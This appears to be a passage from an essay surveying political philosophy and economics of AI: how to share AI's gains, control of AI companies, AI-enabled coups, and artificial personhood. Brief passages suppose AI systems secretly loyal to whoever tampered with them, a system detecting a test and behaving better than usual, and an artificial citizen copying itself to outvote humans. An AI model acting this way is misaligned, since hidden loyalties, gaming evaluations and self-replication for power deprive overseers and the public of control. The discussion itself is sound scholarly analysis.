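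Rawls's difference principle requires the arrangement that does most for this worker, so it rules out the second row. The tax leaves her better off than before AI, but equal ownership would leave her better off still. This holds even if equal ownership makes the economy much less productive, since output would have to fall from 200 to below 80 before she did better under the tax.

Other philosophers, such as Elizabeth Anderson, care less about shares of income than about whether people can deal with one another as equals. With the tax, both the worker and a member of the richest tenth are richer than before AI, but the gap between them grows from about six times the worker's income to thirteen times. Anderson could accept that gap if the country kept money out of politics and gave everyone good schools and courts. Otherwise, the richest tenth could buy influence that the worker cannot match.

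Pettit would ask who can take the worker's income away. Under the tax, half of that income is a payment that the next government might cancel. Equal ownership gives her more security if the law protects her shares and the companies' managers answer to people like her.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick would have refused to judge the outcomes from a table. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received in a just exchange. He imagined a million basketball fans who each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, and nobody has a complaint because everyone paid willingly. On this entitlement theory, the second row may be just, and forcing owners to hand over their shares would be theft.

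Nozick also compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, but that comparison is much less persuasive when the money comes from robots' work. His theory protects property only if it was acquired justly, and people who hold stolen goods must make amends. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Nozick's theory supports this kind of remedy, which compensates particular victims but gives nobody else a share of the profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) takes the broader view that sharing profits would also acknowledge the centuries of human effort behind the training data.

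The example ignores the possibility that a tax would discourage investment and leave output below 200. It also ignores that AI might make some things very cheap, so that $20,000 would buy far more legal advice or tutoring than before, though probably no more land. The table leaves out owners who live abroad and what people lose besides pay when they lose a job. The labour share of 20% is an assumption, and no large economy is close to it.

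### What the payroll data show

Evidence from 2026 shows weaker employment for some young workers but no general loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

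Since November 2022, employment of young people had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. The 19% is how far the first group fell relative to the second (89 is 19% less than 110), not the share of its jobs that disappeared. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers.

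Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the differences also began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll records. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

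Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has hardly changed so far, but they do not measure the labour share. Their results are better evidence about who the transition harms. If employers stop hiring beginners, the harm falls on people who have had no time to save and who may never get the practical experience that seems to protect older workers.

### Steering technology towards workers

Some economists want to change what kind of AI is built before it affects how the gains are distributed. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that engineers, managers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. Workers lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the gains when machines can replace them, but they are still needed when machines help them do something new. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made a similar case from history in *Power and Progress*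 (2023). In the first decades of British industrialisation, output grew while wages barely rose. In their account, workers gained only later, when new industries had created new tasks for them and they had won the right to organise.

Acemoglu and Johnson think American tax law encourages firms to automate too much, because employers and workers pay about 25% in tax on wages while firms pay about 5% on equipment and software. A company may therefore install a self-checkout machine that is hardly more efficient than a cashier. They propose bringing the two rates closer together, subsidising tools that help workers, and giving workers more say over what their employers adopt.

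It is hard to tell which tools help workers, because a tool that assists them can also reduce how many a company needs. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer service agents whose software suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners improved most. At that rate, 87 agents with the software can do the work of 100 without it, so the company needs fewer agents unless customers ask for more help. Customer service is one of the two AI-exposed occupations that SIEPR uses to show how young workers have fared worse than older ones.

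Steering also works only for a time. The economists Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found that a tax on robots can be worthwhile, even though it wastes some output, because it encourages inventors to build tools for workers (discussed in Korinek and Lockwood 2026). The tax stops helping once labour is worth very little. Trammell and Patel add that the more wages rise, the more profitable it becomes to build a machine that replaces the worker. Steering is still worth trying because it could give young workers a decade or two of better jobs, but it cannot be the whole answer if machines eventually do everything more cheaply.

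### Promising the windfall in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign binding contracts to give away part of any enormous profits, and that they sign before they have a serious chance of earning such profits. Its illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, but depend on the company's profits as a share of world output.

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
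|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next bracket and $464 billion on the rest, so it gives away $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. A company that thought in 2019 that it had a 1% chance of such profits would have put the cost of this promise at $649 million. They say they discounted future payments at 10% a year, which would give about $1 billion instead, but that is still cheap. The low cost matters legally because directors must act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for the head of a small company, though they later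 brought him more than $5 billion.

The rates are much lower than they look. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $1 trillion would give away less than $9 billion, or under 1% of its profit, even if it had put a large part of the workforce out of a job.

Many people would prefer a tax, because a democratic government would then decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes may be better overall, but reply that a windfall clause needs only a willing company, not a parliamentary majority, and can send money abroad. They also worry that companies would evade the clause, and OpenAI's history gives some reason for concern. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and promised the excess to its charity, but it removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025. It is easy for a company to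 make such promises while profits are distant, and it has a much stronger reason to escape them when the profits arrive.

### Basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everybody, whether or not they work. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends it as a way to give people real freedom, including the freedom to turn down a bad job. Republicans have a related reason to support it, because a worker who can afford to leave has less to fear from her boss.

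The standard objection to a basic income is that people who could work should not live off those who do. Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. That seems fair when surfers could get jobs, but not when they have looked for work and found that a machine does it for less. There is also a practical worry that people would stop working. In a large American trial, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked only a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group.

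Cost is a bigger difficulty. Paying every American $1,000 a month would take about $4 trillion a year, roughly three-quarters of what the federal government now collects. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If AI reduces wages, the government will lose revenue just as more people need the payment. A basic income therefore leaves open the question of whom to tax.

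### Should the public own the companies?

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them a dividend. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). A survey described in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) found wide support for making the companies hand over half their stock. In Britain, the member of parliament Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth it creates (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

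Sanders's charge of theft concerns how the companies got their wealth, so even a follower of Nozick has to consider it. But if the wrong was using people's writing without permission, then the companies owe writers all over the world, and a fund for Americans would pay many of the wrong people.

Each person would also receive less than the total sums suggest. Cameron's critical essay *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) puts Sanders's fund at $7 trillion. If it paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $820. The payment would rise if AI came to dominate the economy, which is the main appeal of public shares for Korinek and Lockwood. They compare the shares to insurance, because they pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy and destroys wages.

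How the government gets the shares makes a large difference. In theory, a surprise levy on existing capital does no economic damage, because owners can't undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood consider this impractical, since investors would expect the government to do it again. Buying shares with tax revenue avoids this problem but costs money. Sanders's plan looks much more like the levy.

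Defenders of these funds often point to Norway and Alaska, but Cameron argues that AI companies are unlike the industries that usually pay for such funds. The political risks also differ, because Norway's fund invests only outside Norway and spreads its money over thousands of companies. A government that owned half of a few domestic AI companies would also regulate them, and would lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous product. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If he is right, the public would share some of the companies' risks as well as their gains.

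A fund does not by itself make people secure. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the next year the state's highest court ruled that the legislature decides how much to pay. Giving people shares of their own, an idea called universal basic capital, may better protect them against domination. But people with urgent bills would sell their shares, and the rich would buy them. Trammell and Patel suggest that the government might eventually have to limit how fast people could spend their capital, which would protect them from poverty by restricting their freedom.

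### Trammell and Patel's tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think that, if machines can do all the work, only continual redistribution of capital can stop inequality from growing without limit. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Once labour is no longer needed for production, almost all income goes to the owners of capital.
2. Rich owners save a larger part of their income than poor ones, and they can make investments that are closed to small savers, including many AI start-ups.
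3. Their wealth therefore grows faster than everyone else's.
4. In the past, accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, which kept this process in check. With full automation it no longer does.

Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half hold 1%. Much of what the poorer half own is housing, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. They especially favor taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend. They admit that these taxes would slow growth.

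The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. The labour share could fall to 30% and stay there. It could approach zero without machines becoming perfect substitutes for people only if capital kept earning enough to reward savers and replace worn-out equipment, however much capital there was. AI hardware loses value quickly because better models keep arriving. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, even the trillionth machine would have to earn 33% a year.

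He objects that workers would pay for the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 6% after tax. With a 25% tax, a machine has to earn 8% before tax, so firms no longer buy machines that would have earned 7%. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from saving less.

The objection is strong today but weakens as the labour share falls. In the imaginary economy before AI, a 25% tax on capital income would give each person $5,000. If the tax reduced wages by more than a sixth, a worker on $30,000 would lose more than she gained. After AI, the same tax would give her $20,000, as much as her wage. She would then be better off even if her wage fell a lot, provided the tax did not greatly reduce the amount of capital. Albrecht is probably right about the next few years, and Trammell and Patel are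 probably right about the world they describe.

Korinek and Lockwood come to a similar view by another route. While people still do most of the consuming, they would tax consumption first, because this does not discourage investment. A government can make such a tax progressive by charging higher rates on people who spend more. If AI systems later absorb most of the economy's resources for their own growth, a tax on consumption will miss them, and the state should tax their capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the right rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people put today on a dollar of consumption next year. If they value it at 96 cents, the state should take 4% of that capital a year. Under other plausible assumptions the model gives 11%. (Korinek sits, unpaid, on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.)

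A consumption tax would let a billionaire keep her companies as long as she did not spend the money, which is not a problem if all that matters is how well people live. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily let others own galaxies if he had plenty and political life were stable. But he accepts that great wealth tends to become power, and a consumption tax does little to prevent that. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends partly on whether one gives priority to Rawls's concern for the worst-off or to Anderson's or Pettit's concern for relations between people. Mowshowitz also thinks the whole debate wrongly takes for granted that human property will be respected, since AI systems much more capable than people might not respect it.

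### When nobody needs your work

Every one of these taxes and funds requires a government that acts for ordinary people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove its reasons to do so:

1. Governments and companies invest in people largely because people's work brings them taxes and profits.
2. AI could do that work more cheaply.
3. Governments would then live mainly on revenue from AI companies and would gain little from educating people or keeping them healthy.
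4. Rulers who do not need their people tend to neglect them, as in many countries that live on oil.
5. So most people would lose both their income and their power to demand a share.

Kulveit and colleagues add that rulers have always needed human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. Automating these jobs would remove that check. A strike would also fail against an employer who no longer needs the strikers. They think this could happen without anyone planning it, because states and companies that keep people in charge would lose out to rivals that do not.

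The fourth step is the weakest, because being needed for work is one source of political power among several. Drago and Laine themselves discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar oil and gas income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. Norway has both oil and one of the world's most generous welfare states. Retired people in many democracies produce little taxable output, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because retired people vote.

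Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, and that autocrats who provide welfare often do so because they fear revolt. Both points are fair, and they suggest that the argument applies better to autocracies than to established democracies. But no existing case fully tests the argument, because pensioners live in states that depend on younger workers, and the Sultan of Oman still needed human guards.

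Trammell and Patel think people could keep some power without being useful, because power may come from the ability to destroy as well as the ability to produce. Advanced technology may spread the ability to do harm. Kulveit replied, in an exchange Mowshowitz discusses, that threats would give people little leverage over a state run by machines. Relying on threats is also morally troubling, since citizens could hardly meet as equals in a democracy that survives because they could release a virus.

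In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a better objection, that in gradual scenarios of this kind each change reinforces the next and hardly anything pushes back. Societies usually respond to a threat, often before it arrives, with protest, new laws or open conflict. The survey on public ownership may be an early example. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Neither side can show how that contest would end. If Drago and Laine are even partly right, people have more power to obtain a share now than they will have after their work loses its value. It would then be unwise to wait for the labour share to fall before deciding how to divide the gains.

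### Countries that own little

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that these countries had plenty of poorly used labour and could make it more productive by importing machines and methods. If machines replace labour, this advantage disappears. A country with $200,000 of capital per person would have an income of $20,000 per person if capital earned 10% and nobody did paid work. Under the same conditions, a country with $10,000 of capital per person would have an income of $1,000 per person. If both countries saved the same fraction of their income, the first would stay twenty times richer.

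Natural resources would help only a few countries. They bring in about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. But the argument is about relative income, and poor countries could still gain a lot in absolute terms. For example, a village without a doctor has more to gain from an AI doctor than a London hospital does.

Most current proposals would share the gains only within one country. If AI took over the labelling and call-centre work in Nairobi, a fund like Sanders's would pay Americans a dividend but give nothing to the Kenyans who lost their wages. Philosophers who follow Beitz and Pogge would call this unjust, because the same world economy produced the gains and the losses. Rawls's more limited duty to help poor societies would still require some aid. The Windfall Clause does better because its money could go to any country, but it depends on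 the companies' goodwill.

Taxes are hard to extend across borders because capital can move. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors put all their new money into the lower-taxed of two equal countries, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return. At a 100% return, which they think fast automation might allow, it would take no more than a year. Governments already find it hard to cooperate. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main cross-border rules of the global minimum tax on companies.

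A country without AI companies can at least tax the AI services its people buy, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Kenya can charge value-added tax on a chatbot subscription even though it cannot tax a data centre in Iowa. But Kenyan customers would probably pay most of that tax, so it would raise money for schools without taking much from the AI companies' American owners. Poor countries could also buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does, but governments with heavy debts have little to invest.

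## 2023 to 2026: who should control advanced AI, and who counts as a citizen

A country could share the gains from AI fairly and still give its citizens no say in what AI companies build or what risks they take. In 2023 governments mostly discussed those risks as a matter of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced systems from causing serious harm, for example by escaping human control. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that the field's technical agenda was too narrow. They noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

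Lazar and Nelson wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, companies and rules around it. If engineers could make a model do exactly what its owner wanted, the owner would be safer, but everyone else's safety would still depend on who the owner was. Technical research matters too, because it makes little difference who gives a model instructions if no method can make it follow them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging each effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, which is a sensible way to avoid a quarrel over which problems count.

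### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI. Elizabeth Seger and four colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, separated four things that people mean by this.

| What more people would share | Example | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Image generators that anybody can try | A tool that finds new drugs can also find new poisons |
| Development | BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers built to work in 46 languages | Users can modify an open model to do harm |
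| Profits | Taxes on AI companies, or a windfall clause | A badly run scheme can make inequality worse |
| Governance | A citizens' assembly on which models a company may release | Volunteers may not represent everyone affected |

Most technical researchers seem to mean access when they write about "democratization". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how research papers use the word and found that 75% of them did not state a goal for democratization.

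Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence, because the people affected might choose to restrict a dangerous tool. They could let only licensed laboratories run the drug-finding tool and make the medicines available to everybody. Such decisions have to come early. When Google withheld the code for a method of copying an artist's style, one programmer reproduced it in 11 days. Meta limited one of its language models to approved researchers, but somebody leaked it within about a week.

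The argument for putting governance first goes too far when it makes the value of access depend entirely on what the public prefers. A gay teenager still has an interest in asking a chatbot about her sexuality, even if most of her neighbours would rather she couldn't. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes a similar danger in the idea that democracy means discovering the majority's values and organising all of society around them. Public control of AI, like Viljoen's public control of data, therefore needs rights that a majority cannot remove.

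Others doubt that public control is possible at all. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) compares large AI systems to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can operate, and concludes that control of them can hardly be democratised. But people can decide whether and how a technology may be operated without being able to operate it themselves. In 1978, for example, Austrians voted narrowly against switching on a nuclear plant that was already built, and it has never run.

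### Himmelreich against participation

Himmelreich had called the software in self-driving cars a matter of social choice, so one might expect him to welcome more public participation. Yet Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposed the demand that more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI. He made five objections:

- The demand has weak grounds, because legitimacy does not require this kind of participation.
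- It duplicates institutions that already govern AI.
- Participation uses up a lot of resources, which itself leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, since the public can overlook problems and create new ones.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

The landlords' scoring program shows why the last three matter. Suppose a city invited tenants to monthly meetings about the program's design. A tenant with two jobs could not attend. Those who attended might vote to exclude anyone with a criminal record, and the meetings would not make apartments less scarce. A housing agency that had to publish its reasons, hear complaints and answer to the elected council would probably protect tenants better. This is close to Himmelreich's own proposal to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

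His objection about duplication is less convincing for the most advanced models. Cities have housing agencies, but in 2022 no American agency had clear authority to stop a company from training a dangerous model. Seger and colleagues compare AI companies with BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A company under pressure from its rivals may take a risk that falls largely on other people, so someone outside the company needs the power to prevent it.

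Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that participation matters even if it does not improve the results. They draw on Young's view that a just society lets people help determine their own actions and the conditions in which they act. They also cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change its results did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may simply have learned that the results were already good. Another problem is that a company could make people feel heard without giving them any power. The people in the experiment could change the result, which most users of AI cannot do.

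Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, warn against rejecting the democratisation of AI altogether because of a few misconceptions. That is fair, since Himmelreich himself asks how to democratise AI rather than whether to. The disagreement is mostly about which decisions need direct participation and which need a better public agency.

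### A thousand Americans write rules for a model

The best-known experiment in public input took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used an online platform to propose rules for an AI assistant and vote on one another's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, which overlapped by about half with the list Anthropic had written. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

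Anthropic trained one model on each list. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. These results don't support the common worry that rules written by ordinary people would make a model worse.

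The experiment was a weaker test of democracy. The average participant voted on only 34 statements, about 3% of the total, and nobody had to answer anyone else's arguments. The researchers looked for broad agreement, so they set aside the most divisive issues, for which a society most needs a fair procedure. Only Americans wrote the rules, so users elsewhere, such as in Nairobi, would have had no say in the rules their assistant followed.

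In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge models' answers, and in August 2025 it changed parts of its specification in response. Meta has held large forums where members of the public discuss its policies. In 2026 Anthropic asked people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work in addressing them.

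*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) regards Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums as first steps and sets out milestones toward fuller democratic control. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* calls most such exercises superficial. A company can learn a lot from these exercises, but none of them required the company to follow the public's answer. A stronger exercise would choose people by lot, give them time and expert advice, and bind the company to their decision unless a court or legislature overruled it.

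### Who controls Anthropic

We can see who has final control of a company by looking at its shares and board. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its application to sell shares to the public, and completed the sale in November. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

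| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | Trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, and shareholders can amend the trust's powers |
| The seven founders | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | The share loses this power once fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days |
| Everyone else who owns voting stock | The other 49.9% of that vote | They cannot outvote the founders |

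The trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, and its trustees own no shares that might tempt them to put profit first. Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

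The suppliers and lenders a company depends on can also put pressure on it without winning a shareholder vote. According to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Anthropic has committed $417 billion to future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes how the chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and has now bought about $1 billion of its stock.

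A democrat would object that neither the users of Claude nor the public chooses the founders or the trustees. Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would not help much, because votes would still depend on how many shares a person owns, and people who own none would have no say. In Lazar's terms, the company might pursue good ends by careful procedures and still lack authority. One possible remedy is for an elected legislature to appoint some of the trustees, though a government could then use those appointments to reward its friends.

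A republican in Pettit's sense would ask who could stop the founders from using their power badly. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which gives them less reason to put profit first. But they can give it away without losing their vote, so they keep their power, like Pettit's kindly master. The trust is a real check as long as it controls most of the board, but a weak one if the founders can remove it with the help of employees who also own stock and may want its price to rise.

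A classical liberal would object less, because the company disclosed the terms, nobody had to buy its shares, and customers can use a rival's model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. But classical liberals think a factory owner may not expose the neighbours to serious danger without their consent. Similarly, if advanced models could cause a catastrophe, a contract between Anthropic and its investors does not settle what the company owes everyone else. A classical liberal would also object if the company asked the state to protect it from competitors.

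Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a charitable foundation has appointed the directors of the business and can remove them, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. On paper, the foundation has more power over OpenAI's business than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, but that power may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. The old board had a clear legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. The employees might have been right to want him back, but the public had no say in either his dismissal or his return.

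### Rules the companies ask for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, has proposed outside limits on companies like his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but the laws would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

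David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Large companies can benefit from expensive rules because they can absorb the cost more easily than smaller competitors. Testing that costs $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $100 million.

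Yet a company can support a rule that is also good for the public, so we have to look at each part of the plan and not just at who supports it. If the law covers only the most powerful models, the start-up may pay nothing. The waiting period would be a poor way to protect the leading company, because it would hurt that company most by giving its rivals months to catch up. Independent evaluators would limit Anthropic too, if Anthropic does not choose them. The risk of capture is greatest in details such as who designs the tests and whether officials expect to work for the companies later.

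A better complaint is that Anthropic will not do much of this alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company will accept evaluators on its premises but wants the other limits to apply to the whole industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. Both statements may be sincere, and if they are, they are evidence that one company's good intentions will not slow the race and that only a rule for the whole industry can.

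Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This is good evidence against the claim that only a few companies want limits. It is much weaker evidence for Amodei's plan, because the figures are about how fast AI is developing, not who should control it. Someone who wants AI to slow down may not trust companies or the government to make that happen.

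### Seizing power with AI

A government with the authority to block a company's training would have a great deal of power itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could help a small group, whether in a company or a government, to seize control of a country. In outline:

1. Anyone who wants to take power illegally, or to keep it illegally, has so far needed the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
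2. Those people can refuse, resign or warn the public.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems could do much of their work.
4. Such systems might be loyal only to the head of an organisation, or secretly loyal to somebody who had tampered with them. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves.
5. A small group could then take power with hardly anyone else's consent.

This could happen much faster than the gradual loss of economic leverage that Drago and Laine fear, but somebody would have to intend it. The starting point is ordinary history, but the three steps are predictions, and they depend on one group being well ahead, since opponents with similar systems could resist. Still, we can want protection against a coup without thinking one likely, just as the people who wrote constitutions did not expect every general to rebel.

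Davidson and his colleagues recommend that companies train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or office have sole access to the most capable systems. The last recommendation conflicts with the aim of preventing misuse, because it gives more people access to dangerous systems. A reasonable compromise would be to divide control among a few institutions that watch one another, such as a company, a regulator and a committee of the legislature.

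This argument also makes the governance structures of Anthropic and OpenAI look less secure. OpenAI's employees were able to reverse the board's decision because the company could not run without them. Anthropic's founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust. If AI systems came to do the employees' jobs, threatening to resign would no longer work, and the companies' leaders would lose one of the few practical limits on their power.

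### Artificial persons

The danger of a coup comes from AI systems that obey a few people too well. Political philosophers have also begun to ask about systems that might not simply obey, because they had their own principles and aims. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that such a system could be a person with political claims on the rest of us, even if it felt nothing.

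Most writers on the moral status of AI ask whether a system is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start instead from an idea in Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*. Rawls wanted a definition of citizens that people of different religions and philosophies could accept, so he avoided theories of the soul or the mind. He defined free and equal citizens by two "moral powers". The first, a sense of justice, is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them even when cheating would benefit oneself. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

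The sense of justice seems to require the right motive, which may sound like a feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls wanted to rule out citizens who keep the rules only while it suits them, so what matters is whether a citizen would still keep the rules if circumstances changed. We could test this more easily in an AI system than in a human, for example by running it through many simulated votes and checking whether it respects minority rights both when it is in the majority and when it isn't. They admit that a clever system might notice the test and behave better than usual.

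People often pursue aims other than pleasant feelings. An artist may care about her work and be indifferent to her own happiness, and Rawls would not say that she lacked a conception of the good. He distributed liberties, opportunities and income, which help people pursue almost any aim, and he did not give people larger shares for wanting things more intensely. A non-sentient system that aimed to do research could use income to buy computing power and use legal rights to protect its work.

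Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask us to imagine non-sentient systems that have worked alongside people for years, obeyed every law and helped to produce a country's wealth. The humans then tell the systems that they may contribute but will receive nothing, because they have no inner experience. The systems could not disprove this, but the humans could not prove their own sentience to a determined sceptic either. Suppose that an upgrade gave one of the systems the faint sentience of a shrimp and changed nothing else. They think it would be strange if that alone turned something with the moral standing of a chair into an equal citizen.

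They do not think any current system has the two powers. They say today's language models can reason well about moral questions but act on their conclusions too inconsistently, and cannot yet pursue a view of the good for anything like a human lifetime. They expect that developers would have to build these powers deliberately.

### Four responses, and a problem with voting

If a non-sentient system did acquire both powers, a follower of Rawls could respond in four ways:

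- Revise the definition by adding that citizens must be sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that this would make citizenship depend on a disputed theory of the mind and on inspecting people's inner lives.
- Reject the definition and openly adopt a more controversial account of what a person is. Lazar briefly defended this in 2023. He now thinks it gives up the main advantage of Rawls's approach, which is that people who disagree deeply can share it.
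- Extend existing rights to artificial persons on the same terms as human beings.
- Rethink what persons owe one another when they differ so much.

They tentatively prefer the last. Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and in need of cooperation. An artificial person might live indefinitely, work much faster than any human and restore itself from a backup, so it might not need us enough to have a reason to accept fair terms.

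Simply extending human rights to artificial citizens would fail, as voting illustrates. "One person, one vote" works because nobody can produce adult voters whenever they like, but an artificial citizen could copy itself. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters approves a new data centre by 5,200 votes to 4,800. An artificial citizen on the losing side could make 401 copies of itself and win the next ballot by one vote, and with enough computers it could win every ballot.

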